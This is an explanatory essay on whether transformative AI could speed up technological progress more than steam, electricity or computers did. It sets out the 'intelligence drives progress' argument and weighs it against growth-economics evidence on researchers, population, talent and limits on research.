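# Why transformative AI might matter more than earlier technologies: the argument that intelligence drives progress

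## What is the argument, and how would AI differ from steam, electricity and computers?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many people who prioritize AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, think such AI is a real prospect. They often start from the argument that human thinking has driven technological progress, so a technology that could do the thinking might speed up the development of all the others. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

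1. Human thinking has driven past technological progress, and more or better thinking would have driven it faster.
2. AI can do that thinking, in greater quantity or at higher quality than people can.
3. The other things that progress requires, such as experiments, materials and money, will not cancel the gain.
4. The gains will spread from the first working versions into everyday use.
5. So AI may change the world more than earlier technologies did.

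The conclusion is only about how large the change would be, not whether it would be good or whether it makes safety a priority.

Premise 1 contains two easily confused claims, both made by the philosopher Bostrom (2009) in the short essay *Superintelligence*. The first is that every invention and theory has passed through a human mind, which is hard to dispute. The second is that human brain power is arguably the main thing limiting how fast civilisation develops. This is a much stronger claim, because thinking could be necessary for every invention without being in short supply, in which case more of it would help very little.

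A bakery can illustrate the terms economists use for this difference. If the owner hires more bakers and buys more ovens, the bakery makes more bread without anyone learning anything new. But if the same bakers make more bread with the same ovens because someone found a better method, economists attribute the extra bread to total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. They often use it as a measure of technology, although because it is a leftover, it also includes whatever they failed to measure.

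Better methods come from time spent trying things out. An idea production function is an equation that relates the people and equipment used in research to the rate of progress. For the bakery, it would relate hours of trial baking to improvements in the bread. A bottleneck, or "weak link", is a necessary step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. If the oven is already full, a machine that kneads dough in one second will not help the bakery make much more bread. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, every input is essential, so the bakery cannot make bread without an oven, however much dough it kneads.

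In these terms, premises 1 and 2 mean that AI could greatly increase the research effort going into the idea production function. Crawford (2025), in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, writes that research effort, especially the number of researchers, is a key driver of total factor productivity, which is in turn a key driver of economic growth. Premise 3 is that the oven is not full. Crawford, who is optimistic about AI, also relays a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that some tasks gain less from extra intelligence than others.

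### Where the argument comes from

The best-known early version of the argument concerned only one kind of invention, the design of machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) thought that human survival depended on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and capabilities rise faster and faster.

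On this reasoning, the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends its quotation there, but the original sentence adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The argument needs another step to get from machine design to medicines, engines and crops. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. A few years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be better at research than any person, and possibly better than all people together, so its arrival would accelerate progress in every other field. Bostrom added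 that AI software is easy to copy, and cautioned against predicting the effects of superintelligence from the history of earlier breakthroughs.

If "superintelligence" is defined this way, faster research follows almost automatically. The hard questions are whether anyone can build one and what else research requires. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop space travel and an end to ageing "speedily", but he did not say how long the experiments and construction would take, which leaves a large gap in the argument at premise 3.

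The term "transformative AI" has a more practical origin. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was explaining why a grant-maker planned to make AI risk a priority, and wanted a concept tied to effects on the world, leaving aside whether a machine resembles a human mind. The short definition is the one given at the start of this section's argument: a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave a longer definition, under which AI would count if it met any one of these descriptions:

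- It could do everything that human scientists must do, without their help, to develop some other technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, without help and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as a very advanced form of surveillance or autonomous weapon.

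The definition leaves room for AI that lacks many human abilities. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough. Karnofsky used a cautious form of premise 1 to argue from history that transformative AI should be taken seriously. The agricultural and industrial revolutions both seem to have come largely from new technologies and ideas, which people developed by using their intelligence. Two such transitions have happened in about 10,000 years, so another would have precedent.

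### General-purpose technologies and methods of invention

Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea in the 1990s. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) gives steam engines, the factory system, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples.

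The electric motor, which changed manufacturing, farming, shops and house-building, shows how the effects build up. A better motor makes it worthwhile for a factory to redesign its equipment. The redesigned equipment increases demand for motors, so their makers have reason to improve them again. The process can be slow because whoever improves the motor receives little of what the factory gains, so each side tends to invest less than would be best for both.

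If AI were only a general-purpose technology, it would be comparable to electricity. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) argued that it may also be what Zvi Griliches, in his 1957 work on hybrid corn, called "the invention of a method of inventing". Corn breeders had concentrated on self-fertilisation, which gave them more and more specialised natural varieties. Double-cross hybridisation then gave them a procedure for producing many new varieties, each suited to a different locality. Breeders could repeat this procedure wherever farmers planted corn, and on other crops too, whereas a single better variety would have raised yields only where it grew well.

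Optical lenses had both sorts of effect. They were a useful product as spectacles, and in microscopes and telescopes they let people see things nobody had seen before, which led to whole fields of research.

A method of invention can also be narrow. Mice engineered for laboratory use changed biomedical research but did nothing for aerospace or energy. Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, might be both a method of invention and a general-purpose technology, because many kinds of research involve classification or prediction.

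This is a good reason to expect large effects from AI. But Cockburn and colleagues name digital computing as an earlier technology with the same two properties, so the claim that AI differs from computers needs another argument.

### Replacing and reproducing the inventor

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a February 2026 article published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it could "replace and reproduce" flexible human labour. Qureshi regards this labour as the main driver of progress so far. Steam engines and computers amplify what people can do, while a bank's cash machine imitates one small part of it.

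Cash machines did not put all bank tellers out of work, because the tellers could move to other tasks. Qureshi imagines a cash machine that also manages the bank's IT systems, contributes to company strategy and gives customers financial advice, mostly without help and for less than it costs to employ staff. It is then unclear why the bank would employ anyone, because the machine can also do the tasks that people would have moved to. Suppose the same system could do equivalent work for research laboratories, consultancies, newspapers and governments.

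The same reasoning applies to inventors. When a computer takes over a researcher's calculations, the researcher works on the parts it cannot do. For example, the economist Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices (a standard operation in algebra) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. As long as people must make these decisions, the number of capable people limits the amount of research, however good the tools become. AI that also made these decisions would remove that limit.

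The argument depends on AI being easy to reproduce, as well as able to replace human researchers. A machine that could replace one scientist, but cost a fortune and took thirty years to build, would have little effect on the rate of progress. Bostrom noted that once the first AI of a given kind exists, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it on. The supply of researchers would then depend on the supply of computer chips rather than on births and decades of schooling. Estimates of how many copies of an AI engineer might run at once are extremely uncertain, and Qureshi gives a range from thousands to hundreds of millions.

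Jones cautiously supports the contrast. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones described AI as in some sense simply the latest general-purpose technology, but suggested that automating intelligence itself arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors. The abstract of the revised version omits that comparison. It still treats faster economic growth as a distinct possibility but adds that weak links are likely to slow the acceleration.

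The main reason for the caution is the record of the past 150 years. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, describes this record. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, a period in which the country adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many of these inventions automated part of the work of producing new ideas, for instance through better scientific instruments, but none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but users' productivity has risen far less.

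This evidence counts heavily against the simple form of the argument, in which any large improvement in tools for thinking speeds up everything else. It counts less against Qureshi's form, because it covers only partial automation: people kept part of the work in every one of those cases. It is still a reason to expect disappointing results from AI that does most but not all of a researcher's job, because the remaining part could become the new bottleneck. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

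Crawford disagrees about how complete the automation has to be. AI could be to mental work what engines were to physical work, and engines transformed the world even though machines still cannot do every physical task that people do, or even all that horses did. On Crawford's figures, annual world economic growth rose from a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age to several percent in the industrial age. So partial automation has accompanied a lasting change in growth at least once, and the US record since 1870 begins after that change was under way. One case is weak evidence, though. Crawford also still expects AI to take decades to transform most sectors, because people will have to adapt it to each new use.

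### How large a change the argument claims

People use "transformative" loosely in discussions of AI. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) tried to define it more precisely by separating three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Removing electricity now, for example, would very likely kill large numbers of people. The levels differ in how many areas of life the change affects and how extreme it is.

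| Level | What changes | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one area of society, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, enough to shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

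What Karnofsky called transformative AI belongs at the radical level, so the labels can mislead. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote, later found that most people who encountered its definition underestimated how large a change it described, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar but usually means something much smaller. Open Philanthropy compared six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

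Saying that AI will be as important as electricity is a big claim, but the argument is meant to support a bigger one. It is also odd to compare a single technology to a whole revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found no clear evidence that any single technology has ever produced change at the radical level, and historians disagree about how much of the industrial revolution to credit to the steam engine. Such change seems to have come from clusters of technologies, together with other changes in society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone respond that AI may be less like a single technology than like a method that produces a cluster of them, including language processing, computer vision and robotic learning.

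## Has research been the engine of past progress?

The first premise is hard to test because nobody can rerun history with twice as many inventors. Economists have instead checked whether technology advanced faster in times and places with more people, more researchers or more talented researchers.

### More people, more ideas

The most ambitious attempt, Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), covers a million years. It starts from what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A new plough costs the same to invent whether a hundred farmers will use it or a hundred million. So if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

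Kremer's basic model has three parts.

- With the amount of land fixed, output depends on technology (A) and population (p): Y = A × pᵃ. Because a is less than 1, income per person falls as more people crowd onto the same land.
- Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so it settles at the size that the available technology can feed. It therefore grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology. If 1 − a is a third, which Kremer considered a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
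- Technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person. This is a very simple idea production function.

Together these give a population growth rate of g × p/(1 − a). Doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, whereas in ordinary exponential growth that rate stays constant.

Kremer's data fit this pattern until recent decades. Population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, by 0.073% from then until 1600, and by about 2% in the 1960s. At those rates it would double in roughly 1,900, 950 and 35 years. In 1960 three electrical engineers used a similar equation to project, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth slowed long before that date. Kremer attributes the slowdown to people having fewer children once they are rich enough, which breaks the link from better technology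 to more people.

Kremer also compared regions that had almost no contact with each other after rising seas flooded the land bridges around 10,000 BC. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have been the most advanced when contact resumed around 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², around 1500 | Technology, as Kremer describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
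| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Agriculture, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | Last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after isolation |

If technology were unrelated to population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order. This is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and four cases are too few to separate those causes from population. The model also predicts far fewer people in the Americas than Europeans found there.

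A more serious problem is the quality of the population figures. Kremer took most of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) argues that the atlas's pre-1500 figures for most countries are little more than guesses. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cited a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet gave figures back to 400 BC. They also defended their world total for the year 1 partly on the grounds that it fitted the exponential curve they expected.

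Kremer had answered part of this objection in advance. He argued that random errors would make the relationship harder to find, and that filling gaps by assuming steady exponential growth would bias the data against a theory of accelerating growth. This is a reasonable reply about the gaps, but it doesn't address Guinnane's point that McEvedy and Jones often estimated a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. Where they did so, a match between technology and population is partly a result of their own assumption.

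In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a one-off jump fits the evidence at least as well.

One commenter on Garfinkel's essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that a theory of separate jumps needs more adjustable numbers than a theory of continuous acceleration, and that the better data since 1500 show acceleration. Another pointed out that growth can accelerate without being strictly proportional to size, but their own estimate starts in 10,000 BC, so it also depends on very old figures. Although Karnofsky has used the same feedback loop to argue that this century could be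 unusually important, he calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

There is stronger evidence for the weaker claim that growth rose a great deal, whether smoothly or in one step. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, considers this certain because earlier generations would have been too poor to survive if incomes had grown as fast before 1870 as they did afterwards. A single step would support premise 1 less than a long acceleration would, because trade, institutions and the use of coal were changing at around the same time.

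### Why steady growth has needed more researchers

For recent decades, economists can count researchers instead of using the whole population as a stand-in. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity, and measures how each changed in several industries.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip density grew by about 35% a year for decades, but each doubling now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in the industry therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every ten years. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, summarises two of the other cases. Yields of major US crops rose by a steady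 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth has slowed.

One explanation is that people find the easy improvements first. A baker who has already fixed the oven temperature and the rising time has to work harder for the next 1% improvement. Kremer's paper includes Charles Jones's version of the idea production function, which allows for this. Technology grows at the rate g × p ÷ A¹⁻ᵠ, where φ measures how much existing technology helps with further research. Kremer's basic model sets φ at 1. If φ is below 1, growth slows as technology (A) rises, unless the number of researchers rises too. In the long run, technology then grows at the rate n/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. If φ is one half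 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year.

This result can be used on both sides of the argument about AI. If growth has stayed steady only because the number of researchers kept rising, growth will slow when that number rises more slowly, and AI could keep it rising. On the other hand, an 18-fold increase in research effort did not make chips improve any faster, so a large number of AI researchers might also achieve less than expected. In Jones's equation, a one-off jump in the number of researchers speeds up growth only for a time. For growth to stay faster, the number of researchers must keep growing faster than before, so AI's lasting effect would depend on whether the supply of AI researchers kept expanding after the first large increase.

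The word "harder" is also open to question. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the Bloom paper, points out that chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made them some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did, so it is hardly surprising that it needs 18 or 25 times as many researchers. Measured by the density added, each researcher achieves over a million times more than before. The dispute is partly about whether to expect growth at a constant percentage rate. But living standards are usually compared in percentages, and in percentage terms the finding of Bloom and colleagues still holds.

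*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts the finding but adds that people also get better at finding ideas. According to the post, the second effect has usually been stronger, because the long-run historical pattern is acceleration. This framing is sensible, but Guinnane and Garfinkel dispute the evidence for that pattern.

A more direct challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). Bloom and colleagues inferred the output of ideas from productivity growth, so they would count an excellent seed that no farmer planted as a failure of research. Fort and colleagues instead counted patents, using 45 years of data on all US firms that patent. They found that patents per unit of research input have risen on average. Productivity still tends to grow faster at firms whose patenting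 grows faster, but the growth that patenting doesn't account for has declined.

In a 2025 version, according to Asterisk, the ratio of patents to research spending had risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data varied too much to be sure it had risen at all. The number of "breakthrough" patents per research dollar had tripled. These are patents whose text is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. However, the stock market value of the average patent fell. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets have become worse at rewarding good inventions, but it could also mean that the typical patent now protects a smaller idea.

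If Fort and colleagues are right, extra research effort still produces good results, which supports premise 1, but the economy has become worse at using them. AI that only produced inventions might then add to those that firms are already slow to use.

### What exceptional minds add

Premise 1 is about better thinking as well as more of it. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied this in mathematics, where research needs little equipment. They followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000, and compared their scores with their later doctorates, publications, citations and prizes.

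Higher scorers did better on every measure. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics programme. Because participants took the test as teenagers, later success cannot have influenced the measure of talent. The link is still a correlation, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on whether the talent was innate or came from practice. Olympiad problems also differ from research problems because contestants know each one has a solution.

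Talent was not enough on its own. Participants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers than participants from high-income countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that the whole group could have published 10% more if participants from poorer countries had not been at a disadvantage.

The Olympiad study compares individuals, so it cannot show whether a field gains when more talented people join it. Better evidence comes from the 1930s, when Nazi Germany dismissed Jewish scientists and some of the chemists among them emigrated to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, compared US patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields and stayed elevated into the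 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

Émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with American prospects in mind. They again found a substantial increase. The effect came from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields. The result is an impressive case of a few people changing what many others worked on, but some of the newcomers would presumably have invented something elsewhere, so the gain for American invention as a whole was probably smaller than the 31% gain in those fields.

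The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied a case where this problem was more visible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States and partly displaced American mathematicians who worked on similar topics, because university posts and journal pages were limited. AI mathematicians would not need professorships, but they would still compete for people's attention, including that of anyone who has to read and use their results.

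### How much growth comes from formal research?

The evidence so far suggests that more researchers and exceptional talent often help, but it does not show what share of economic growth comes from research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue that the share is much smaller than leaders of AI companies tend to assume.

Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 1.9% a year, and total factor productivity grew by about 0.8% a year. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points a year to research paid for by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research. The total of 0.4 points is half of the growth in total factor productivity, but only about a fifth of the growth in labour productivity. About half of labour productivity growth came from giving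 workers more equipment. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the rest.

Erdil and Barnett conclude that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work, because the US spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They also doubt that AI could take over research first. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others included preparing tissue samples, operating equipment and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

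Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. They also think broad automation could make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does today. Their disagreement with the overall argument is mainly about how AI would bring about such a large change.

The one-fifth figure may understate the importance of research, because much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, and these spillovers are difficult to measure. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if all growth in total factor productivity came from research, as Bloom and colleagues assume, 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, against about 0.6% for 1% more labour. However, 1% more research costs much less than 1% more labour. On those figures, an extra dollar might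 still raise output several times more if spent on research, although firms would have little reason to spend it there if others received most of the benefit.

Growth accounting attributes the gains from buying computers to capital, yet firms could not have bought computers in 1988 if nobody had invented them. In the economist Paul Romer's theory of growth, adding more of the same machines brings smaller and smaller gains, and new ideas keep further investment worthwhile. If research stopped, growth might therefore eventually slow by much more than a fifth. This shows that research is necessary, but not that doubling it would double growth.

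Official figures for research also leave out most of the thinking people do at work, such as when a nurse finds a quicker way to hand over patients or a machinist works out why a part keeps cracking. Including this informal problem-solving makes premise 1 more plausible, since management and learning on the job also depend on thought. But it supports Erdil and Barnett on the practical question, because AI would have to work in hospitals and workshops to contribute.

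Finally, GDP is a poor measure of some of the benefits of research. It counts what a country produces for sale or through public services, but does not directly count extra years of life. A cheap vaccine that saves many children may add little to GDP for decades. Someone who cares mostly about AI's effects on disease should therefore put limited weight on its share of productivity growth.

### Cleverness and accumulated culture

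These studies don't rule out a different explanation of progress. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others argue that humans owe their success mainly to learning from each other. Each generation inherits tools and methods that no individual could have worked out alone, makes small changes, combines them, and passes on the ones that seem to work. On this view, a society's size and the amount of contact between its members matter more than how clever its cleverest people are.

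Prehistory gives this view some support. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Even if modern brains are only 40,000 years old, which is controversial, people had them for tens of thousands of years before they had farms, writing or cities, so a capable brain cannot be enough. Kremer would attribute the delay to the small population, about four million in 10,000 BC. Henrich's explanation includes both population size and how well people were connected.

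Tasmania is the standard example. Archaeological evidence shows that its people once made bone tools, and Kremer reports that they lost the ability after the sea cut them off. Henrich argues that this happened because learners try to copy the most skilled toolmaker they know, and most of the copies turn out a little worse. In a large population, a few learners will surpass their teacher through luck or insight, and others can then copy them. In a small population, this may happen too rarely to make up for the worse copies. The case is weaker than its fame suggests, because it is hard to rule out that Tasmanians found bone tools less useful than before.

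This challenges the idea that a lone superintelligence could think its way to new technology, but it is much less of a challenge to the idea that AI could transform research through millions of copies that communicate. If progress depends on numbers and exchange, those copies could be very good at accumulating culture. One copy could pass a working method to all the others exactly, so they would not suffer the gradual losses of skill that Henrich describes. They could also start from a large part of what humans have already written down.

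But copies of one system may not count as separate minds in Kremer's model, where a larger population helps because each additional person has another chance to come up with something new. A million copies with the same training may try the same things and overlook the same possibilities, and so provide far fewer than a million chances. Different training, instructions or experience could make them more varied, although nobody knows by how much. They would also need to find out which of their new methods worked. Earlier societies often did this by using a method for years, and faster communication would not by itself shorten that wait.

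## What could AI minds add that more human minds could not?

A growing human population also supplies more thinking, so the case for AI depends on what programs could do that extra people could not. One possible advantage is that more chips can run more copies of a program. Another is that each copy might think many times faster than a person. A third is that an AI might have ideas that no group of human researchers would have.

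The number, speed and quality of AI minds help with different problems. Number helps when a job divides into parts, as when a thousand chemists each test a different molecule. Speed helps when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, where a thousand mathematicians may not finish much sooner than one. Quality helps when people lack the right idea and more hours of ordinary work would not produce it.

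### How many researchers could run on a stock of chips?

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) summarises "powerful AI" as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments, and could work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could use the chips that trained it to run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow equipment or software might limit them. These numbers are Amodei's expectations, not measurements.

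Suppose a company has one million chips and runs each AI researcher on ten of them, at ten times human speed. It could then run 100,000 copies. Each copy can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, so it would do 87,600 hours of human work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years to do the same. Together, the copies would do about 4.4 million researcher-years of work every year. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that there are roughly ten million human researchers in the world.

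| Chips needed per copy | Copies on one million chips | Researcher-years per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 44 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 4.4 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | 440,000 |

The inputs are illustrative, and the answer varies a hundredfold depending on the number of chips per copy. The calculation also assumes that every copy is as good as a human researcher, that no copy has to wait for an experiment to finish, and that the company uses all its chips for research. If many copies have the same ideas, the useful total is even smaller.

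Running copies faster also usually means running fewer of them on the same hardware, because each copy needs more computing power. Companies already offer some choice of speed. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a mode that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at 14 times its standard speed, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report.

### A century of progress in a decade

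MacAskill and Moorhouse focus more on how quickly the number of AI researchers could grow than on how many could run today. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies that could run by 25 each year, doubling it about every two and a half months, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

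MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times faster than human effort. This ratio compares percentage growth rates (2,400% against 4%), not current size. Something that grows very fast from a tiny base can contribute little for years. The difference in growth rates starts to matter around when AI systems together can do as much research thinking as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades and possible well within one. If there were 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, growth of 25-fold a year would take them past ten million in about 17 months.

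MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort technological progress requires, using an idea production function that allows for easy discoveries running out and researchers duplicating each other's work. By their estimate, research effort would have to grow 600-fold over a decade to achieve a century of progress in that time. Human effort growing at 4% a year would take more than 160 years to increase that much, while AI effort could do it within the decade by roughly doubling every year.

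"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" considers a cautious scenario in which the largest training runs stop growing by the time AI matches human research effort, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises its estimate of the growth needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The cautious scenario still exceeds this by a factor of 1,000, and the paper concludes that such rapid progress is more likely than not.

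The margin is so large that the exact growth rate matters less than it first appears. Growth of about 2.5-fold a year would be nearly enough. The weaker part of the argument is the tenfold allowance for experiments and equipment, which MacAskill and Moorhouse assume out of caution rather than estimate from data. If thinking cannot replace some of the experiments, even a millionfold increase in thinking will not make up for not running them.

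They reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could provide a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. Whether that would be enough depends on what people want from progress. Someone waiting for a cancer treatment would not accept a century of new mathematics, however extraordinary, in place of a century of medical advances.

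The inputs date from early 2025, and the easiest to check has turned out too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR, an evaluation organisation that measures task length by how long a skilled person would take, has since found that the doubling is faster.

This supports the expectation that AI will become good enough to do research, but it does not test the estimate of 25 times as many copies each year. The tenfold annual fall in cost comes largely from newer models that match GPT-3.5, released in 2022, at a tiny fraction of its price. Research needs the most capable models, and their greater efficiency may go toward longer thinking, which would leave fewer copies running. AI Forecast Ledger also relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models in the summer of 2026.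 But both companies were in a price war with Chinese competitors, so the lower prices may partly reflect lower profits.

### Could intelligence have a ceiling?

Number and speed would matter even if each AI doing research were no better than a good human researcher. Many people expect AI to become much better, but the AI researcher François Chollet argued in March 2026 that intelligence may have an upper limit. On his view, intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns what it has into results, and efficiency cannot rise forever. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which achieves little once the ball is nearly spherical. He accepts that the smartest people are not quite at the limit, and that machines will have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from computers and other tools.

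Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to behave like earlier technologies, make a related argument. They think that many real tasks have a lot of irreducible error, which is the error that remains after the best possible use of the available information, and that people already come close to this limit. For example, a baker who knows the weather, the day of the week and last year's sales can predict tomorrow's demand fairly well, but no amount of thought will reveal that a coach full of tourists is about to break down outside.

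Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about his project with Kapoor, that most tasks are not like chess. Chess players can see the whole board and are limited by how far ahead they can calculate, so computers went far beyond them. If most tasks are different, games give a misleading idea of what AI can do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two good reasons to doubt that human researchers are near a general limit on ability. First, people do science with abilities that evolved for survival, and it would be a strange coincidence if that made the human brain close to the best possible for proving theorems. Second, people differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields an exceptional researcher can be hundreds of times more productive than colleagues. Part of that gap probably comes from reputation, funding and luck, so it overstates the difference in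 ability.

The ceiling could also vary from task to task. The economist Noah Smith (2026) suggests that people may be close to it in everyday judgement but not in mathematics. He writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like any other fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch. A ceiling that varies is more plausible than a single limit for all thinking. It also means one has to consider how much additional intelligence would help with each task, which Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence.

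### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor made their argument testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Forecasting is a useful test because a model cannot have memorised answers that do not exist yet.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reversed that opinion, and he now thinks AI is close to top human performance. He has been working with an AI forecasting company, but independent tests suggest the same.

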